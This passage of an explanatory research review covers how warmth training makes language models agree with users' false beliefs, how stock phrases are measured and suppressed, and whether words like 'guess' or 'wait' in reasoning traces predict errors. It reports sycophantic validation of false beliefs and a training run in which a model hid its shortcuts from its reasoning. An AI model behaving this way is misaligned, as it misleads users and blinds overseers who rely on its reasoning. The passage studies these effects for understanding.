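| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories (Disinfo) | 5.4 points |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 points |

Across all four tests, after allowing for differences between models and tasks, warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points and multiplied the odds of an error by about 1.5. The gap in error rates between the warm models and the originals grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness.

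Three checks make explanations other than warmth less likely. First, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained some of the models on "cold" versions of the same conversations, with the answers rewritten to be direct and neutral. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Second, the warm answers were shorter, but warmth training still raised errors by 7 points after adjusting for length. Third, the warm models did about as well as the originals on the MMLU knowledge test and the GSM8K mathematics problems, except that the smallest model, Llama-8b, lost 8.6 points on MMLU.

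This is better evidence than the goblin episode that a stylistic habit can accompany a serious fault. The rewritten answers were supposed to contain the same facts as the originals, and the researchers checked a sample of 50, but models trained to imitate them became less accurate. The researchers suggest that in human writing, warmth often goes with avoiding disagreement. A model that learns the friendly tone may also learn to avoid disagreeing.

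The experiment compares two versions of each model, so it supports the claim about training better than the claim about individual answers. Nearly everything a warm model writes is warm, including its correct answers, so a reader can't use tone to pick out the wrong ones. To support the claim about individual answers, a study would have to show that a model's warmest answers are also its least accurate.

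The Oxford Internet Institute (2026) cites the myth that coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models reject it, but a warm model might begin, "Coughing is an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack". This leaves a dangerous belief uncorrected, which is a better reason for concern than the word "interesting". A warm opening followed by "no, that won't help" would be just as friendly, and it would be safe. Wu and colleagues make the same distinction in their review. An assistant can flatter a user without any verbal tic, and it can reject a false claim while repeating stock phrases.

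Telling a model to be warm, without any training, sometimes had a similar effect, though it was usually smaller and varied more between models and tasks. People who ask a chatbot for a more sympathetic tone may therefore get somewhat less accurate answers, particularly if they also tell it what they already believe.

### Removing the phrases

Removing verbal tics might improve a model's answers if the tics are part of how it reasons badly, but would harm them if the tics somehow help. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) built tools to suppress overused patterns and then tested the models.

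They use "slop" more narrowly than the copy-editors did, to mean words and phrases that a model uses far more often than people do. For each model, they generated 2,000 pieces of creative writing and calculated:

overuse = frequency in the model's text ÷ frequency in human text

In Google's Gemma 3 12B, the sequence "heart hammered ribs" (with small words such as "against" removed) was 1,192 times as frequent as in human writing. The pattern "It's not X, it's Y" was up to 6.3 times as frequent in the models tested as in human writing.

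Their first tool, the Antislop Sampler, works while a model is writing. It waits until a complete banned phrase appears, goes back to the token where the phrase began, and lowers that token's probability:

new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

The setting s runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which effectively bans the word. The sampler lowers the word's probability and then picks again from the plausible options. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model gives "tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and "mural" 0.0005. With s at 0.2, the probability of "tapestry" falls to 0.0099. That is still about 20 times the probability of "mural", so the sampler still allows the word. In a story where several other words would fit, it would choose one of them. The method therefore mainly removes uses that the passage doesn't need.

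The sampler removed all the banned patterns at full strength without lowering the writing scores, but it slowed the model by 69% to 96%. So the researchers also developed a training method, final token preference optimisation (FTPO). Each training example stops just before a banned phrase would begin. Training makes the phrase's first token less likely and several alternatives more likely, and it penalises changes to the model's predictions for the rest of the vocabulary. For comparison, they trained the same model on the same kind of examples with DPO, an established preference-training method.

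| Version of Gemma 3 12B | Banned patterns removed | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Writing quality | Long stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 88.8% | 59.0% | 67.8 | 51.3 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 87.6% | 55.9% | 68.9 | 47.5 |
| FTPO, 4,000 patterns | 90% | 88.0% | 56.5% | 67.3 | 49.4 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 88.9% | 59.2% | 67.5 | 52.3 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 84.7% | 54.1% | 63.0 | 36.6 |
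| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 86.4% | 57.1% | 54.6 | 26.9 |

FTPO training removed most of Gemma's stock phrases and left it about as good at mathematics. Its knowledge score fell by three points with the shortest list of banned patterns but didn't fall with the longest, so removing the phrases probably didn't cause the drop. Mistral Small's and Llama 3.3 70B's scores changed by less than one point on both tests, although training removed only 66% of the banned patterns from Llama.

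DPO removed fewer patterns than FTPO and did more damage, especially to long stories. This suggests that the training method, rather than the loss of clichés, caused the harm.

These results are evidence against the idea that such phrases are part of how a model reasons, but they are weaker evidence about truthfulness. Paech and colleagues drew the patterns from fiction, and phrases about hammering hearts are already rare in solutions to school mathematics problems. Most of the warm models also kept their scores on MMLU and GSM8K while making more mistakes elsewhere, so stable scores on these tests can't rule out a change in how truthfully a model answers a sad or mistaken user. The writing scores came from AI judges, which have their own stylistic preferences.

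A more relevant experiment would suppress phrases such as "you're absolutely right" and "genuinely" and then repeat the warmth researchers' questions, including those containing false beliefs. If errors fell, the phrases themselves would be leading the model towards agreement, but if errors stayed the same, the phrases would be only a symptom.

A developer can also use these tools to tidy a mediocre model's prose without making its answers more accurate, so the absence of tics is poor evidence of quality.

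### Do better models have fewer tics?

Tics might still help people choose between chatbots if weaker models had more of them. The largest set of figures on both tics and overall performance comes from *NC Bench*, a benchmark built by Novelcrafter, which makes software for writers. Its *AI-isms* leaderboard scores 118 models, some in several settings, with a higher score for fewer tics. NC Bench also gives each model an overall score that covers creative writing, following instructions, extracting data, working with other software and handling several languages.

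Models with fewer tics tend to score better overall. The 20 with the fewest tics average 89%, the middle 20 average 82%, and the 20 with the most average 79%. Across all 118 models, the correlation between having fewer tics and scoring higher is about 0.47. If two of these models were picked at random, the one with fewer tics would have the better overall score roughly two times out of three.

That overstates how much tics reveal about ability, because the tic score is part of the creative-writing score, which counts towards the overall score. There are also large exceptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the second-highest overall score, 94.4%, but ranks only 63rd for avoiding tics. ByteDance's Seed 1.6 Flash ranks seventh for avoiding tics but scores just 73.3% overall. It also scored 69.1% on NC Bench's *AI-ism word frequency* test, which counts only overused words, ahead of the much more capable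 Claude Opus 4.6 at 63.8%.

Model age may explain much of the correlation, because the best-known tics have faded in newer models, which are also generally more capable. Many models near the bottom of the tic ranking are older, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, and many near the top are newer, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

One way to remove the effect of age is to compare each model with itself. NC Bench tested ten models both with and without their reasoning modes, including these five:

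| Model | Tic score without reasoning | With reasoning | Overall score without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 91.6% | 84.3% | 93.2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 82.7% | 85.4% | 83.9% | 91.5% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 80.8% | 81.8% | 76.5% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.2% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.7% | 88.1% | 92.4% | 95.0% |

Reasoning raised the overall benchmark score of all ten models, by an average of 5.9 points. The tic score rose in six models and fell in four, with an average gain of only 0.4 points. This is the most useful evidence in the data about reasoning, and it suggests that tics and reasoning ability are largely separate.

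Comparing tics with an independent measure of ability suggests a similar pattern, but only three models are compared. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single index. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 155.6 and GPT-5 scores 150.0, with overlapping margins of error, and an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 144.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest score and the most tics, but GPT-5 has fewer tics than Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is rough, because the two organisations may have tested different versions or settings.

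No matched data of this kind appear to exist for the current leading models. Novelcrafter's *NC Bench* front page lists results for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon, but gives no tic scores beside them. Single-test results exist, such as the 80.25% for overused words that NC Bench (2026) gave a horror story by Qwen 3.8 27B in September, but one story can't establish a model's habits. Wu and colleagues reviewed the evidence in October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest releases. Druck's counts cover recent models, but any ranking based on those counts would depend on the choice of patterns.

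Ranking models by how much they pad their answers could produce yet another order, because the words on a list of tics can be absent from padded answers and frequent in terse ones. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) tested 76 models on more than 300 prompts for which a short reply is best, such as a factual question or a request for one line of code. The typical amount of unnecessary text differed about tenfold between models.

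NC Bench checks for tics in fiction, where there are few facts to get wrong, so even an up-to-date leaderboard of this kind would not show whether tics mark less truthful answers.

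## Do the words in a model's written reasoning predict its errors?

Words such as "guess" and "stuck" in a reasoning trace can be a useful warning that the answer is wrong. Most other wording is weak evidence about whether the answer is right, especially outside mathematics. An opening such as "wait" doesn't show that the answer is still undecided.

A trace could still reveal more about a model's errors than a finished answer does. Preference training shapes the finished answer and tends to penalise hedging. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) points out that the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason rewards a correct answer whether or not the trace is valid. A model can therefore write "I'm stuck" without penalty if its final answer is correct. A model also writes the trace while it is working on the problem, so failed attempts and corrections stay in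 the text, whereas a finished answer usually leaves them out.

A model's written reasoning, or trace, isn't a full record of how it reached its answer. A trace can omit something that influenced the answer, or include expressions of doubt that had no effect on it. Researchers therefore have to test whether the words predict errors. Companies often hide complete traces, so most of these tests use open models or older commercial ones.

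### "Guess", "stuck" and other warning words

Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025), in *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, studied DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which both provide their complete traces. The models answered 4,428 mathematics problems from a test called Omni-MATH and 2,088 open-ended questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a much harder test that covers many subjects. For each word, the researchers calculated:

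relative accuracy = accuracy of answers whose traces contain the word ÷ accuracy of all answers

They did this separately for each model and test, and ignored words that appeared in fewer than 300 traces. The relative accuracy of "guess" in R1's work on Omni-MATH was 0.42. R1 got 72.5% of all the problems right, so it got only about 30% right when its trace contained "guess". The same calculation gives these approximate accuracies for other words:

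| Trace contains | R1, Omni-MATH | Claude, Omni-MATH | R1, HLE | Claude, HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (all answers) | 72.5% | 69.1% | 8.6% | 9.2% |
| "complexity" | 36% | 49% | 5% | 5% |
| "guess" | 30% | 55% | 6% | 7% |
| "stuck" | 37% | 54% | 6% | 7% |
| "hard" | 47% | 55% | 5% | 8% |
| "probably" | 57% | 52% | 7% | 7% |

On the mathematics problems, R1's odds of error were about 6 times as high when it used "guess", which makes the word as useful a warning as the rare phrase in the earlier example of 1,000 answers. Claude's odds on the same problems were only 1.8 times as high when it used the word. On HLE, R1's odds were 1.5 times as high, but a reader would gain little from the warning because R1 got more than 90% of those questions wrong anyway. The HLE figures are also uncertain, and the margin of error for Claude's use of "stuck" includes no effect.

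Some of the 25 words most consistently linked to errors, such as "positions", "four" and "called", don't express doubt. They probably reflect the type of problem. Both models got more than 75% of Omni-MATH's algebra problems right but less than 60% of those in discrete mathematics, which includes problems about counting and arrangements. "Hard" and "stuck" may also partly reflect how difficult the problem is.

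Length could also explain part of the pattern, but the words seem to carry information that length doesn't. On Omni-MATH, R1's accuracy fell by about 6 percentage points for every extra 1,000 words of trace. But when Vanhoyweghen and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict errors, length was the least useful feature, and adding it to the 25 words made the predictions worse.

No word reliably predicted a correct answer. The words with the highest relative accuracy were mathematical terms such as "equation" and "therefore", because both models did better on HLE's mathematics questions than on most of its other subjects. Only "so" was associated with higher accuracy for both models on both tests, which could be due to chance. The same asymmetry appears in finished answers, where hedges tend to be more informative than certainty phrases.

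The researchers also tested a simple rule that treats an answer as wrong if its trace contains any of the five worst words. They scored the rule with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. It scored 0.305 on Omni-MATH and 0.215 on HLE, while the confidence that the models reported as a percentage scored only 0.065 and 0.085. If half the answers were right and both kinds of mistake were equally common, a score of 0.305 would mean judging about 65% of answers correctly, and 0.065 would mean about 53%. The rule predicted errors better than the models' stated confidence did, though the researchers seem to have chosen the words partly from the answers they tested them on.

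### What a small correlation means for one answer

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues also measured overall hedging as the share of sentences in a trace that contain at least one hedge. More hedging was associated with lower accuracy, but the correlations were small, from −0.24 to −0.04. With thousands of answers, even a correlation of −0.10 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but that doesn't make it useful for judging a single answer.

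One way to see this is to take a trace with a hedging rate one standard deviation above the average, which means that it hedges more than about 84% of the others if the rates follow a bell curve. If accuracy falls steadily as hedging increases, then:

expected accuracy = p + r × √(p(1 − p))

Here p is the model's overall accuracy and r is the correlation. For R1 on Omni-MATH, this gives 0.725 − 0.24 × 0.447, or 62%. The table also shows the approximate AUROC that each correlation implies.

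| Model and test | Correlation | Implied AUROC | Overall accuracy | Expected accuracy of a heavily hedged trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, Omni-MATH | −0.24 | 0.65 | 72.5% | 62% |
| Claude, Omni-MATH | −0.14 | 0.59 | 69.1% | 63% |
| R1, HLE | −0.10 | 0.60 | 8.6% | 6% |
| Claude, HLE | −0.04 | 0.54 | 9.2% | 8% |

Even in the best case, a reader who rejected R1's heavily hedged mathematics answers would throw away more right answers than wrong ones. Hedging could still help someone who has a thousand answers and time to check only a hundred, since the hundred most hedged should contain more errors than a random hundred.

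The weak results are partly due to the list of hedges, which includes "should", "would", "often" and "essentially". In a mathematical argument, these words often express no doubt. For example, "the two sides should be equal" may state what the solver is about to check. "Guess" and "stuck" are harder to use without expressing doubt.

Difficulty can also distort the link between hedging and error. About 10% of the sentences in a typical Omni-MATH trace contained a hedge, compared with about 20% on HLE. Pooling the two tests would make the link look much stronger, mostly because HLE is harder. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* avoided this problem by comparing attempts at the same question, and still found more hedges in wrong attempts on one of its tasks.

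### "Because" and "might" in short explanations

Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, had GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 label what teachers said in mathematics lessons and briefly explain each label. The labels included "restating", for repeating a student's words, and "pressing for reasoning", for asking a student to explain an answer. The researchers compared 30,300 of the models' labels with those of trained educators. The models' explanations justify a label and don't record the steps towards it, so they are closer to finished answers than to traces.

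Explanations of correct labels contained 0.18 causal words, such as "because" and "therefore", per 100 words, compared with 0.12 for wrong labels. Tentative words such as "might" and "could" were five times as common in explanations of wrong labels, and words such as "think" and "realize" were twice as common. "But" and "however" were about equally common in both.

The causal words are less useful for predicting errors than they might seem, because almost every explanation, right or wrong, contains none. In explanations of about 20 words, a rate of 0.18 per 100 words means that roughly one correct explanation in 28 contains a causal word, compared with one wrong explanation in 42.

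Ahtisham and colleagues interpret the tentative words as signs of the models' own uncertainty, but their main example of a wrong label doesn't fit this well. In it, Gemini writes that the teacher is clarifying the idea that a measurement "might not be the whole volume". The "might" is part of the idea discussed in the lesson, and Gemini describes what the teacher did without hedging. Similarly, an explanation that mentions students' "thinking" counts as using a thinking word even if the model expresses no opinion of its own, because a word count can't distinguish the model's own views from what it describes.

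The researchers then trained a program to predict from the words of an explanation whether its label was correct. It was right 81% of the time, compared with about 54% for always guessing the more common verdict. But much of what it learned was about content. For the label "restating", the word "verbatim" suggested a correct label and "rephrase" suggested a wrong one. A teacher who rephrases a student's words isn't restating them, so the explanation contradicts the label. A reader who knew the definitions could spot the same mistake by reading the explanation.

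The program was less successful with Claude Sonnet 4.5 than with GPT-5 and o3. Ahtisham and colleagues suggest that Claude's explanations of wrong labels read more like its explanations of correct ones, and that the method may work less well as models write more fluently.

### Traces outside mathematics

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA*, compared mathematics directly with other subjects. They measured surface features of traces from three small open models: length, number of steps, sentence length, repetition, variety of vocabulary, the share of digits, and the density of hedges, of connectives such as "therefore" and of backtracking words such as "wait". They then fitted a statistical model to predict from these features whether each answer was right, using 500 questions per subject. The AUROCs for the original models were:

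| Model | Mathematics (MathQA) | Medicine (MedQA) | Elementary science (OpenBookQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The researchers also tested three further trained versions of each model. Across all the versions, 18 of the 24 results for medicine and science were between 0.50 and 0.60, three were higher, and three were below 0.50. With 500 questions, each result has a margin of error of about 0.06, so many can't be distinguished from guessing. Hedges were only one of the features, so a reader who looked at hedges alone would probably do no better.

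The difference probably arises because mistakes in mathematics leave more traces in the text. When a calculation fails, a model may repeat steps, change its method or write more, but it can list the wrong side effects of a drug as fluently as the correct ones. Xiong and colleagues likewise suggest that medical and scientific answers depend more on stored knowledge than on anything visible in the wording.

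Training can make the wording more or less informative. When the researchers rewarded Qwen2.5 only for correct answers, the AUROC in mathematics fell from 0.67 to 0.59. Their own method, CoRA, raised it to 0.74. CoRA uses this reward:

reward = A(1 + 0.2T) − 0.2(1 − A)C − 0.1 × max(C − Q, 0)

A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. C is the probability the model gives to its chosen answer, and Q is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the trace supports that answer. T is highest when C and Q are both high and close together. If the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.95 and the trace is rated 0.6, the reward is −0.19 − 0.035, or about −0.23. At a probability of 0.5, the reward is −0.10. The model loses less when it is unsure of a wrong answer, and it gains most from right answers that the trace supports well. For the other two models, however, the changes in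 AUROC were small enough that they could be due to chance.

### Words linked to confidence

Hedges in a trace don't always go with low confidence in the answer. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, looked for phrases that predict how confident a model is when it finishes reasoning. Seven models worked on multiple-choice questions about mathematics, general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. After each trace, the researchers added "So, the answer is" and recorded the probability the model gave to its chosen option. They then fitted this equation:

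predicted confidence = β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + β₃f₃ + …

Each f is how often a phrase of one to five words appears in the trace, adjusted for length, and each β is that phrase's weight. The fitting method, lasso regression, sets the weights of unhelpful phrases to zero.

"Maybe", "perhaps" and phrases containing "hmm" were linked to higher confidence, while "really stuck" and phrases about checking for mistakes were linked to lower confidence. Some of the phrases probably reflect the subject of the question. "Energy" and "salary" were also linked to higher confidence, and "denote" and "subtract", which are common in mathematics, to lower confidence. A model may write "maybe" more often on reading questions, where it tends to end up assigning a high probability to one option whatever words it used.

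These results are consistent with the finding that "probably" and "possibly" accompany wrong answers. The models in Ozaki and colleagues' study were overconfident, and the AUROC of their final confidence was between 0.50 and 0.60. A phrase can therefore accompany higher confidence without higher accuracy.

To test whether the phrases cause overconfidence, the researchers told the models to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence. Calibration error fell in six of the seven models and stayed the same in the other. But it also fell in five of the seven when the researchers encouraged the models to use those phrases. Opposite instructions mostly had the same effect, so the phrases are unlikely to be the main cause of overconfidence. Some changes in accuracy were also too large for a few phrases to explain easily. Phi-4 mini's accuracy fell from 66% to 25% when encouraged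 to use the phrases, and Qwen2.5's rose from 27% to 50% when told to avoid them.

### Does "wait" do any work?

Many reasoning models repeatedly write "wait", "hmm" or "alternatively", much as other models repeat "genuinely". If these words help a model notice its mistakes, banning them should lower its accuracy. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng, 2026) tested this on two small models derived from DeepSeek-R1.

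In one version of the experiment, the prompt told the models to avoid the words. This worked badly, and sometimes the models wrote "wait" more often than before. In the other version, the researchers set the probability of completing a banned word to zero, so the models couldn't write it. They also ran two controls. One banned a random set of ordinary words, and the other banned words that appeared about as often as the reflection words. These are the percentages of problems that the models solved on the first attempt:

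| Model and test | Nothing banned | Reflection words banned | Random words banned | Equally frequent words banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 63.7 | 66.0 | 61.5 | 64.9 |
| 7B, MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 38.7 | 41.5 | 39.0 | 39.4 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 21.6 | 23.4 | 20.1 | 20.5 |
| 7B, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.2 | 89.5 | 88.8 | 88.4 |
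| 1.5B, BIG-Bench Hard | 28.0 | 28.5 | 25.7 | 27.5 |
| 1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 7.7 | 8.9 | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 15.1 | 10.1 | 7.3 | 10.0 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 78.6 | 75.6 | 74.6 | 74.4 |

Banning the reflection words raised accuracy on both general tests. In mathematics, it lowered accuracy in three of the four cases, by up to 5 points. The exception was the larger model on AIME 2024, where accuracy rose by 1.8 points, or about half a problem on a 30-problem test.

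In every row, banning the reflection words did less harm, or more good, than banning the other words. Yu and colleagues conclude that the effects are specific to reflection words. But banning the other words may have done more harm because they included words that a solution often needs, such as "total", "first" and "number". Part of the gain on the general tests could also come from shorter responses, since the researchers stopped every response at 4,096 tokens and a model that checks itself less is more likely to finish within that limit.

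The models could still check their work without the banned words. In one GSM8K response after the ban, the model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the question and changed its answer. The researchers used GPT-5.4 mini to look for checking and revision in the larger model's GSM8K responses, and almost all the responses that contained them before the ban still did afterwards. Checking is therefore partly separable from the word "wait". Similarly, removing stock phrases from Gemma left its mathematics almost unchanged.

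A further reason to doubt "wait" is that models keep writing it after they have settled on an answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, located the point where this happens in traces from gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B. They cut each trace after every sentence, made the model answer immediately and recorded its confidence. The gain from sentence i was:

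gain = confidence after sentence i − confidence after sentence i − 1

The sentence with the largest gain marks the "commitment boundary". The change is usually abrupt. In gpt-oss-20b's traces, the largest gain was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma often reached this boundary after 13% to 23% of its trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

To check that the text after the boundary mattered less, the researchers changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they altered 20% of those after it. The later text still had some effect, since altering half of its numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs.

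Scalena and colleagues then counted sentences that opened with words such as "wait", "but" and "check". These were about as common after the boundary as before it, and no word's frequency changed in the same direction in all three models. A reader who sees "wait, let me check" can't tell from those words whether the answer is still open. The researchers left out questions that the models could answer correctly without a trace, so the results may not apply to easy questions.

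### Signals inside the model

A model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally, can predict errors much better than most of its words do. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained *probes*, which are simple statistical models, to predict from two small models' hidden states whether their answers to 1,500 mathematics problems would be right. Half the problems were easy and half were hard. After only four tokens of the trace, a probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.84. Trace length combined with the model's uncertainty about its next token reached 0.59 at best.

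Four tokens are only a few words, such as "Okay, let me see", so the probe's predictions can't be based on the quality of the reasoning. They must be based on what the model has already computed about the question, much of which is how difficult it is. Qwen3-8B, the main model in the study, got 85% of the easy problems right and 32% of the hard ones. The AUROC after four tokens was still good within each group, at 0.77 for the easy problems and 0.72 for the hard ones. But each group covers a range of difficulty, so finer differences between problems could explain some of these results too.

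David also stopped every response at 512 tokens, which is very short for a reasoning model. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been unfinished, so the probe may have been partly predicting which problems need a long solution.

Other researchers track the model's uncertainty through the whole trace. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* finds that uncertainty tends to fall over the trace for both right and wrong answers, but differs clearly between them in some stretches. The pattern over the whole trace strongly predicts correctness in mathematics and logic. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses 128 attempts at each question by a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. A program trained to summarise the model's token-by-token confidence separated right attempts from wrong ones more clearly than the raw figures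 did.

Methods like these require a model's hidden states or token probabilities, which chatbot users rarely have. Applying Vanhoyweghen and colleagues' list of words takes only the text of the trace.

Internal confidence may also explain why "wait" appears where it does. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter models and identified every sentence in which a model proposed an answer that it could have stopped at. A trace contained about eight such proposals on average, but in about 87% of traces they all gave the same answer. At least half of the proposals before the last one were immediately followed by a word such as "wait" or "but". Most of these words therefore introduced another check of the same answer.

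The researchers then looked for a pattern in the hidden states that corresponds to confidence. After each proposal, they made the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9, and calculated:

confidence direction = average hidden state for high ratings − average hidden state for low ratings

Adding this direction to the hidden states at the end of a proposal lowered the chance that the next word would be "wait" or similar by 22 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model. Subtracting it raised the chance by 36 to 42 points. So when a model writes "wait" after proposing an answer, the word probably reflects low internal confidence in part, rather than just a random habit, though an answer the model has low confidence in can still be right.

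Changing the words had a less consistent effect. Cheng and colleagues selected proposals that led to backtracking and replaced each with a confident sentence, such as "Therefore, I am confident that the answer is" followed by the same answer. The chance of a backtracking word changed by between −6 and +1 points, whereas adding the confidence direction at the same places lowered it by 48 to 71 points. Replacing a model's last proposal with an uncertain sentence had more influence, raising the chance of backtracking by 30 to 33 points, though in Qwen 3 even a neutral replacement raised it by about 10. The wording of a trace can therefore affect what a model does next, even if it is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

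Some of the doubt is useful. When the researchers made the models slightly more confident from the start, traces became 8% to 20% shorter, but average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points. On one set of competition problems, Olmo 3's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. When they waited until the model had written 5,000 tokens before raising its confidence, traces were still somewhat shorter and most of the lost accuracy returned.

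### When training targets the wording

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) proposes a special marker that a model writes in its trace when it is unsure. The marker would avoid the ambiguity of words such as "might", but in some of the paper's examples the model uses it and answers correctly, or omits it and answers incorrectly. The trace can also contain a mistake when the marker is absent and the answer is right. Asked which element discovered in 1782 has the symbol Te, a model correctly answers tellurium but writes in its trace that the element was discovered in copper mines in the Urals. Franz Müller found it in gold ore from Transylvania.

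Any such signal can also weaken if developers train against it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them, which someone relying on the reasoning would miss, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

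The same thing could happen to "guess" and "stuck", which may be informative partly because nobody has trained models to avoid them. In an invented example, a model gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong, and "guess" appears in the traces of 60 wrong answers and 20 right ones. An answer with the word in its trace therefore has a 75% chance of being wrong. The developer then penalises the word, and the model drops it from nine in ten of those traces but guesses as often as before. "Guess" now appears with 6 wrong answers and 2 right ones, so a developer who only counted the word would conclude that the model had almost stopped guessing. An answer with the word in its trace still has a 75% chance of being wrong, so checking that rate would not reveal that the word now identifies only 6 of the 200 wrong answers, down from 60.

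## Do people trust confident phrasing, and do they learn to discount it?

People trust an answer less when it contains a hedge, and they notice fewer errors in reasoning that contains certainty phrases. They can learn to correct for misleading confidence if they quickly find out which answers were wrong. Without that feedback, they may keep trusting a model that is wrong every time. No experiment appears to have tested whether people learn to discount a particular phrase, such as "clearly" or "genuinely".

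How readers react matters even when a phrase carries no information, because it can still mislead them.

### First impressions

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how well people can judge a model's answers from its explanations. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). Its 301 participants each saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers.

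When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates were only slightly better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones:

| Model | AUROC of internal confidence | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities indicated fairly well which answers were wrong, but little of that information reached the reader. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better than the others.

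Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy, which may partly be due to the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions that covered the whole range of the models' internal confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, which is probably worse than participants were used to.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", whether or not the answer was right. Each step down in confidence lowered people's estimates for all three models. They also varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words and its short ones had 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and the statement of confidence.

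People had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, but the extra text didn't help them spot wrong answers. The AUROC of their estimates was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation was inconsistent or when the answer came with sources.

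A stock phrase such as "here's why this works" adds only a few words, so its length alone probably has little effect. A habit of restating and signposting every point could add many more. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that preference training may be one reason explanations are too convincing, since people tend to prefer detailed ones.

When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because they seldom knew enough to replace an answer they doubted. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

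### Hedges and caution

The exact form of a hedge may also matter. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in 2023. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" for one group and "It's not clear, but" for another. The researchers added these hedges at random to both right and wrong answers.

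| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

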